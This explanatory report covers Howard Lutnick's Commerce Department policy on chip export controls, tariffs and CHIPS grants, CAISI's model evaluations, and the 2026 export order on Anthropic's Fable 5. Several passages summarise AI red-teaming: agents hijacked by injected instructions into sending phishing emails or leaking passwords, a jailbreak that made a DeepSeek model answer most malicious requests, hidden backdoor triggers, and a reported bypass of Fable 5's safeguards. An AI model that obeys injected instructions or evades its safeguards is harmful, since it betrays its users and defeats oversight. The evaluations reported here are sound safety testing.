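# Howard Lutnick, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and chip sales to China

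## Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department's powers over AI

Howard Lutnick is an American businessman and the Secretary of Commerce, the cabinet member responsible for trade and industry. He spent 41 years at Cantor Fitzgerald, a New York financial firm, most of them as its head, and rebuilt it after the September 11, 2001 attacks killed 658 of its employees. He raised money for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, argued publicly for Trump's tariffs and co-chaired his transition team. The Senate confirmed Lutnick 51 to 45 on February 18, 2025, and he was still in office in December 2026.

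The Commerce Department has four ways of influencing AI. One is technical standards and testing, which is the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a measurement laboratory with no power to regulate. Companies follow its standards because customers and other governments expect them to. The government's office for testing advanced AI models is part of NIST, and Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

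The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports and keeps a list of goods and technologies that have both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. A company that wants to send a listed item to certain countries or buyers has to ask BIS for a licence. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications, but BIS issues or refuses the licence and can attach conditions.

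In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress also gave the department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States and $11 billion for chip research. The department has a role in tariffs too. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Secretary investigates whether imports threaten national security and reports to the President, who can then tax or limit them. Lutnick can therefore use this law to recommend a tariff on chips, but Trump decides whether to impose it.

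### The Senate hearing of January 2025

Lutnick gave his views on most of this to the Senate Commerce Committee on January 29, 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just startled Washington with an AI model that it said cost far less to build than American ones, and senators from both parties wanted to know what he would do about it.

According to Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*, Lutnick told Senator Deb Fischer that DeepSeek had relied on open models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and on large numbers of chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. He said that Chinese buyers had found ways around the rules on those chips, and that China was free to compete but should "stop using our tools to compete with us." He also told Senator Ted Budd that the Chinese had broken in and stolen intellectual property.

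He offered no evidence of theft, and he conflated practices that call for different remedies. Meta publishes its open models for anyone to download, so a Chinese developer can build on one without stealing it or evading a licence. Senator Eric Schmitt raised the possibility of distillation, where a developer puts a huge number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. Distillation is hard to police at a border. BIS has the most control over chips, because they have to be physically shipped.

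Lutnick thought even that control was weak. He told Budd that export controls without tariffs behind them were a game of whack-a-mole, because China finds another route whenever the United States blocks one. He proposed that a country that got around the controls should face tariffs on everything else it sold to the United States, but he didn't specify a rate or what would trigger the tariffs. Axios (2025) noted that few policy specifics came up that day.

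Senator Elizabeth Warren later raised the idea in written questions, published by the Senate Banking Committee, to Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's nominee to run BIS. She asked about allied countries whose companies step in and sell China what American companies may not, and she read Lutnick as saying that tariffs could press those countries to stop. Kessler said he would consider using the foreign direct product rule, an existing rule that extends American controls to some goods made abroad.

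In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley instead called DeepSeek an export-control failure and blamed the Commerce Department. They said the department gave in to corporate lobbying and took too long to close a loophole, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up on Nvidia chips. If they are right, tariffs to punish evasion of the rules would have helped little, because the rules allowed those sales.

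Enforcement also takes staff. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in a written question that BIS had the same budget as ten years earlier and twice as many licence requests. Lutnick replied in the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) that proper resourcing was critical, but he did not name a sum. He also would not predict what would happen to the Biden administration's export rule on AI, which he was about to inherit.

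Lutnick told several senators that the department should set AI standards the way NIST had set cybersecurity standards, which he called the gold standard of the world. He said it should do so with a light touch, and that other countries would end up following American rules. Senator Brian Schatz asked what would replace the AI Safety Institute, as the testing office was then called, and said after hearing this answer that it was still unclear to him. When Cantwell asked about the institute again, Lutnick told her "it's standards not safety," though he allowed that the two might turn out to be the same concept.

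A standard sets out how to measure something, such as how often a model gives false answers. In a safety test, somebody runs a particular model to find out whether it can do something dangerous. Cantwell asked Lutnick about both in written questions, and he answered only that NIST should ensure American leadership on standards.

### CHIPS money and the stake in Intel

At the hearing, Lutnick called the CHIPS Act an excellent down payment on bringing chipmaking home and promised Congress "the benefit of the bargain." But when Senator Ed Markey asked whether he would honour the grant contracts that the previous administration had finalised, Lutnick said he could not promise to honour what he had not read.

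The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, then argued the point with Markey. Cruz said that Biden's officials had loaded the contracts with demands Congress never voted for, such as day care and climate measures, and that companies that wanted some of the money had little choice but to accept. Markey replied that no company had to sign, but that those that do are bound by the terms.

As commerce secretary, Lutnick sided with Cruz in that argument. On March 31, 2025, Trump signed an order creating the US Investment Accelerator, a Commerce Department office that helps companies planning to invest more than $1 billion get through federal rules and permits. The order also put the office in charge of the CHIPS grants and directed it to negotiate better deals than the Biden administration had. In June, Lutnick told senators that some of the Biden awards had been too generous and that the department was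 renegotiating them.

His main example was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It had raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion, while its award stayed at $6.6 billion. It is hard to know how much of the increase came from renegotiation, because Trump was also threatening tariffs on imported chips at the time and TSMC's biggest customers are American. Renegotiation also makes investing riskier, since a chip factory takes years to build and a company that has seen one administration reopen another's signed contracts has to allow for the next one doing the same.

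Intel had won CHIPS money under Biden, and the government later took shares in the chipmaker in exchange for funds it would otherwise have given as grants. Lutnick argued that taxpayers were putting up the money anyway, so they should own something for it. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, objected that government ownership of part of a company is a step towards socialism. The stake also creates a conflict of interest, because the government rules on Intel's export licences and sets the tariffs that Intel's foreign rivals pay.

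Lutnick went furthest on research funding. He had told the committee in written answers that research was critical to technological leadership and that he would review NIST's semiconductor programmes. In August 2025 he ended the department's agreement with Natcast, a non-profit company that was to receive up to $7.4 billion to run a national centre for chip research. He argued that Biden's officials had no legal authority to set up the company and had filled it with their allies, and he gave NIST control of the work. But Congress had asked for a centre that government and industry would run together, and Natcast was the body meant to do this. Without it, the companies and universities that had planned around the centre no longer knew who would run it or on what terms.

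### Tariffs on chips

Like grants, tariffs give companies a financial reason to build in the United States. The department opened a Section 232 investigation of semiconductor imports in April 2025. Lutnick had given the reason at his hearing, where he told Senator Andy Kim that the country was too reliant on Taiwan for both its security and its businesses.

In a September 2025 television interview, Lutnick proposed that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips that America needs. Taiwan was making nearly all of the most advanced ones. He argued that the United States could not help Taiwan in a crisis if the chips it needed to respond were made there, and that making half of them at home would give it the means to act.

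Many Taiwanese think instead that the world's dependence on their factories gives other countries a reason to defend them, and that moving half the production away would weaken that reason. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said within days that her negotiators had not discussed such a split and that Taiwan would not agree to one.

The 25 percent tariff that followed in January 2026 was much narrower than the talk around it. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that it covers only processors within certain bands of performance and memory speed, which include AI chips but not ordinary laptops. It also has seven exceptions, for uses such as research, repairs, start-ups and consumer electronics. The most important is for chips going into American data centres, where companies train and run AI models.

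This differs greatly from what Lutnick had told the Senate. He had said he preferred across-the-board tariffs to targeted ones, and had complained that 560,000 requests for exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs were too many.

The data-centre exception greatly weakened the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the US imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and that importers paid the duty on hardly any of it. A 25 percent tax on the whole amount would have come to almost $36 billion. Lutnick's department was due to deliver a report by July 1 that would help determine whether the exception continues. It had not published one as of late August, according to Stan.

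By then the administration was preparing a wider plan that could cover finished goods containing chips, including laptops and data-centre servers. Trump had already set a 15 percent tariff and minimum prices on products made from polysilicon, CNA's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026) reported in August. Polysilicon is a raw material for chips and solar panels and comes mainly from China.

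Lutnick confirmed on September 2 that the work was under way. International Business Times' *Lutnick Confirms Trump Admin Is Working On Tariffs On Key Industry* (2026) quotes him promising a "targeted, thoughtful" policy based on the principle "if you build here, you don't pay." The policy was modeled on the administration's treatment of medicines, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). At that point the January tariff was still in force, and the administration had not settled the wider one.

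Technology companies object more to the timing than to the aim. They told the administration that new factories take years, perhaps decades, to build, and that until then they have to buy from Malaysia, South Korea and Taiwan. Those three supply more than 90 percent of the world's chips, according to International Business Times. Chips were already scarce. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in June that applying the 25 percent rate to data centres would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and reduce employment by 243,000 jobs. It also estimated that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity.

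That group's members include large data-centre operators, so it has a strong incentive to produce a high estimate. Its estimate also assumes that the full rate applies. The administration was considering exemptions for companies that invest in American chipmaking, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. Generous exemptions would lower the cost considerably, but they would also reduce the pressure to build in America, which the tariff is meant to create. The importer pays the duty, so a data-centre operator that makes no chips could end up paying for its supplier's investment decisions.

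On December 6, 2026, Lutnick was still aiming for a half share, saying that American-made chips would come to supply 50 percent of domestic use, up from under 2 percent when Trump took office, EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* reported. The 50 percent is a forecast and does not show how much the share has grown so far.

### Robots and factory work

Lutnick justifies all this partly by the jobs it would create, and he has been fairly open that the factories he wants will run on robots. In television interviews in April 2025, he said that iPhone assembly, which employs vast numbers of people in Asia, would move to the United States and be done by machines. He said Americans would work as the mechanics, electricians and technicians who maintain the robot arms and air-conditioning systems. He presented these jobs as good lifelong careers that people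 could train for without a university degree.

There is some demand for such technicians. At Lutnick's confirmation hearing, Senator Cynthia Lummis cited a chip industry estimate that it would need another 115,000 workers by 2030, and she said TSMC had struggled to find specialists for its Arizona plant. But factories buy robots to employ fewer people, so Lutnick's plan could bring back much of the production with only a few of the jobs. The technicians who maintain an assembly line will be a small fraction of the workers who once stood along it.

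It also depends on machines, some of which the United States imports. On October 28, 2026, after a report from Lutnick, Trump issued the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026). A tariff on imported robots may help American robot makers, but it makes equipping a new chip factory more expensive.

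## How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of Biden signing a broad executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became its first director in February 2024. It had a budget of $10 million. Britain, which also set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, had started its own effort with £100 million.

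The institute tested what advanced models could do and wrote guidance for developers on reducing the risks. In March 2024 Kelly also wanted it to work on watermarking, which marks AI-generated material so people can recognize it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. In San Francisco, the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar offices. It also tested unreleased models jointly with the British. It could test only the models that companies chose to share. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024.

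The institute's future was in doubt by the spring of 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January. In February the administration dropped plans to send institute staff to an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance urged other governments to deregulate. CIO Dive noted that NIST faced proposed budget cuts and was losing key staff. Lutnick had already told the Senate that he wanted standards rather than safety.

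### The statement of June 2025

Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He then gave CAISI six duties that were much less dramatic than this language.

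CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It would write guidelines with the rest of NIST, now about "security," and help industry develop voluntary standards. It would develop testing methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It would also keep signing voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security.

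But Lutnick told CAISI to focus those tests on "demonstrable risks," and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Cyber risks are fairly easy to demonstrate, because a tester can give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it breaks in. The wording could exclude dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, such as a future system that resists human control. It also fits poorly with harms that build up slowly across society, such as the spread of convincing fakes. The six duties do not include Kelly's watermarking.

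The main addition was work on foreign AI. Lutnick asked CAISI to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people use foreign models, and assess who is ahead. He also asked it to look for foreign influence and backdoors in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a secret trigger. Finding one is very hard because the tester doesn't know which trigger to try, so a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

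The international work changed the most. The old institute had tried to agree on tests with allied governments, whereas CAISI was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and secure American dominance of international standards. These aims could undermine the testing, since other governments have less reason to trust measurements from an office that also promotes American products. Still, cooperation with Britain survived, and a year later the two countries' testers were evaluating a Chinese model together.

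It is unclear what Lutnick's complaint about censorship and regulations referred to. He gave no example of censorship, and the institute, like the rest of NIST, could not regulate anyone. Its guidance and tests were voluntary. The closest thing to a rule was the requirement in Biden's order that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, and Trump had already revoked that order. If Lutnick had argued that voluntary standards tend to become binding, as customers write them into contracts and legislatures copy them into laws, the argument would have applied equally to the standards he wanted CAISI to write.

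Several people thought that little had changed. Brad Carson, president of the AI policy non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson wanted Congress to make sure that CAISI had enough money and authority. The trade publication FedScoop also described the office's main role as about the same, according to Ground News' *The Wiretap*. *The Wiretap* also quotes Lutnick describing CAISI as a place where people "voluntarily go." Software trade groups liked the voluntary approach.

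Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised to hold AI systems to national security standards but also promised that those standards would not limit innovators. The removal of the word "safety" drew more notice than protest. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* nevertheless said that Lutnick did not seem to be abandoning safety concerns. Britain had already dropped the word in February, when it renamed its own office the AI Security Institute.

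Carson was mostly right about the testing of American models, which continued much as before. CAISI's work on Chinese models was new, and Lutnick used it in a way the old institute's leaders had never used their own work.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first big evaluation on September 30, 2025. It covered three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had alarmed senators in January, and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

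The testers compared the models on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, some public and some CAISI's own. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

The security gaps were larger. The testers tried to hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, by slipping malicious instructions into their work. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around a model's refusals, the same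 DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick said the report made it clear "that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." The results support the first claim better than the second. A business that builds an agent on DeepSeek has reason to worry about hijacking, but the risk comes from weak defences in the model, which some American models may share. The risk isn't evidence that DeepSeek or the Chinese government is attacking anyone.

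Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without built-in refusals, pressed this point in an angry essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He observed that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors or spying. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run them on their own computer without sending data to China. Hartford also complained that nobody outside CAISI can check its private benchmarks and that it did not test American models for American bias.

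Some of this criticism is fair, and the lack of a test for American bias is a gap. But Hartford was wrong that CAISI left out other open models, since it tested gpt-oss. The evaluation also went out of date quickly. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2, the same week, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* also shows how much censorship can depend on language. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English.

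In the spring of 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated how many months China was behind. It used item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI's staff found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities into scores.

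V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the lag at about eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old.

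The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a well-known public benchmark of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, but not on tests they have never seen. This is a good answer to Hartford's complaint about secrecy, although outsiders still have to trust that CAISI built the private tests well. The lag is also an average, and in mathematics V4 Pro was within about three points of GPT-5.5.

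The 2025 price result had reversed about seven months after Lutnick described a rival that was both worse and more expensive. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, evaluated a model that another Chinese company had released in June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level with an American model from December 2025. In hacking, it matched one from February 2026. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most plainly malicious requests, but it never refused to build software exploits when the testers didn't say they meant harm. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals entirely, so the tests show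 the least that a determined person could get from it.

That month CAISI and Britain's institute also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited the result in a letter to Lutnick in August. Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had asked for them to be published. CAISI's published evaluations support his complaint, with censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 but none for V4 Pro in May or GLM-5.2 in July.

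By then there was a dispute about whether CAISI should publish at all. The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that the White House was reining in the office. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, the Republican who had asked Lutnick about Chinese theft at his hearing, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also noted that an executive order of June 2 had assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to test models' hacking abilities in secret.

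There is a decent case for withholding some results, because a detailed report on which free model is best at breaking into computers is useful to criminals, but the case for withholding censorship scores is much weaker. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results came out after the reported order, so the order either took effect slowly or had exceptions. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

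### Tests of American models

CAISI worked more quietly with American developers. In 2025 its staff looked for security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems so that the companies could fix them. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets people test a model while its developer and the owner of the test data each keep their material private. Companies are reluctant to hand over unreleased models, and testers don't want their questions to leak.

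On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

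Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails. It was less of a change for CAISI, whose mandate had included such agreements from the start. But the models had changed. Anthropic had been talking to officials about Claude Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities, and more people in government now wanted to know about such abilities before a model's release.

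Six days later, the announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal.

CAISI also lacked steady leadership and had little money. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days as director in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. The budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends. That is tight, because evaluating even one advanced model takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing time.

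In the spring, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

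Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the office more attention and money. These predictions could both turn out to be true, but if the findings stay unpublished, outsiders won't know whether anyone has softened them.

On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page are almost word for word the ones Lutnick announced in June 2025.

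### The AI Action Plan and state laws

Much of CAISI's work after the summer of 2025 came from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23 of that year. In it, the White House told CAISI to work with leading American developers on national security risks, and to study Chinese models for censorship and publish the results where appropriate.

The plan also told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a 2023 guide to managing the risks of AI that organisations build or buy, by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions are probably the best clue to what Lutnick had meant by censorship, because many conservatives think that advice about misinformation pushes companies to suppress opinions that officials dislike. But the framework is voluntary, so the deletions release no company from an obligation.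 Removing the references to misinformation also seems inconsistent with CAISI's own work, which included counting the misleading statements that Chinese models make about politics.

State laws do bind companies, and the administration has tried to stop them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI rules as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that gave Lutnick 90 days to publish a review identifying state AI laws the administration considered onerous, including any that force a model to alter truthful answers. The order also created a team at the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to withhold some leftover broadband money from states with onerous AI laws.

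AI companies reasonably complain that following fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small firms. But the administration wants to remove state rules before Congress has passed a national one, and CAISI's voluntary tests would not replace state rules because a company can decline them. The order is also weaker than it looks, because a president cannot repeal a state law and a commerce secretary cannot repeal one by putting it on a list. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. A state that lost its broadband money could also argue that Congress never made the money depend on AI policy.

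## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and CAISI's authority

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the version for the general public, relied partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that stop the model from answering requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that somebody who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

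A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with an advanced model before release. Taking part was voluntary, and the order ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the American and British governments before releasing it. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company who said the US government had approved the release.

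On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick that required it to get a licence from BIS before giving either model to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

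Lutnick backed down in two steps. On June 26 he let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

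In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, but he did not say what change would be enough. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) noted that Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, which would make it easier to obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

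### How using a chatbot became an export

BIS normally controls a technology by putting it on a public list. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. According to the legal site Just Security, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter was broader than any previously known.

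BIS could not rely on its list this time. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have added the weights of advanced models, but Trump's BIS dropped it in May 2025. Lutnick cited two other provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
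- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, under which BIS can demand a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The order covered people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the regulations call this a "release" of the technology and treat it as an export to China. Lutnick's order covers ordinary users only if answering a foreigner's question counts as releasing the model to them.

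Many lawyers doubt that the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) export authority covers remote use of a model. Somebody who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and that all three were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it.

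The department's best answer is probably that distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, does transfer some of that model's technology. But the rules already deal with something similar in ordinary software. They restrict the release of source code, which programmers write, but not of object code, which the computer runs. BIS does not count handing over object code as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source. The Harvard Law Review essay raises the reasonable question of why distillation should be different.

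Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered whether the government could control the models' answers instead. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. Anthropic would clearly have released the answer, because the user receives it. But this argument would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's order also blocked harmless ones, such as help with homework. A ban that broad makes sense only if Anthropic's filters can't be trusted to separate the two.

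The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the problem.

The provision on military intelligence is also a poor fit. It concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick applied it to Canadians and everyone else, and he did not identify any military intelligence use. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all," according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. (An API is a connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

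A court might still have upheld the order. Rozenshtein thought its legal basis was plausible, and Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual grounds for concern. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a ruling, chose to negotiate instead.

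### The dispute over the risk

The order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He thought the weakness was serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said its response had damaged the government's trust. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives this account some support, citing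 a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 down voluntarily.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the software flaws involved were minor and already known. It argued that withdrawing models for weaknesses like this would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make safeguards perfect. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had produced the same results. If so, the order did little to keep these abilities from China.

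More than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government on June 14 to lift the order. They said that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good," and that China's best models were only months behind, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Taking the tools away would therefore hurt defenders of American systems more than attackers. The signatories had an interest in getting their tools back, but they also have daily experience defending these systems.

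The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was, but officials may have been more worried about the next weakness. Fable 5 has Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that gets past them much more broadly. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, gives the case for stopping access first and arguing about the technical merits later. That approach is reasonable for a weekend when a model is three days old, but it is harder to defend for 18 days, when models that could do the same things remained available.

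Some people suspected a political motive behind the export order. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to send similar letters about comparable models. But OpenAI was also under pressure. It initially released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to.

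### CAISI's tests of the safeguards

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

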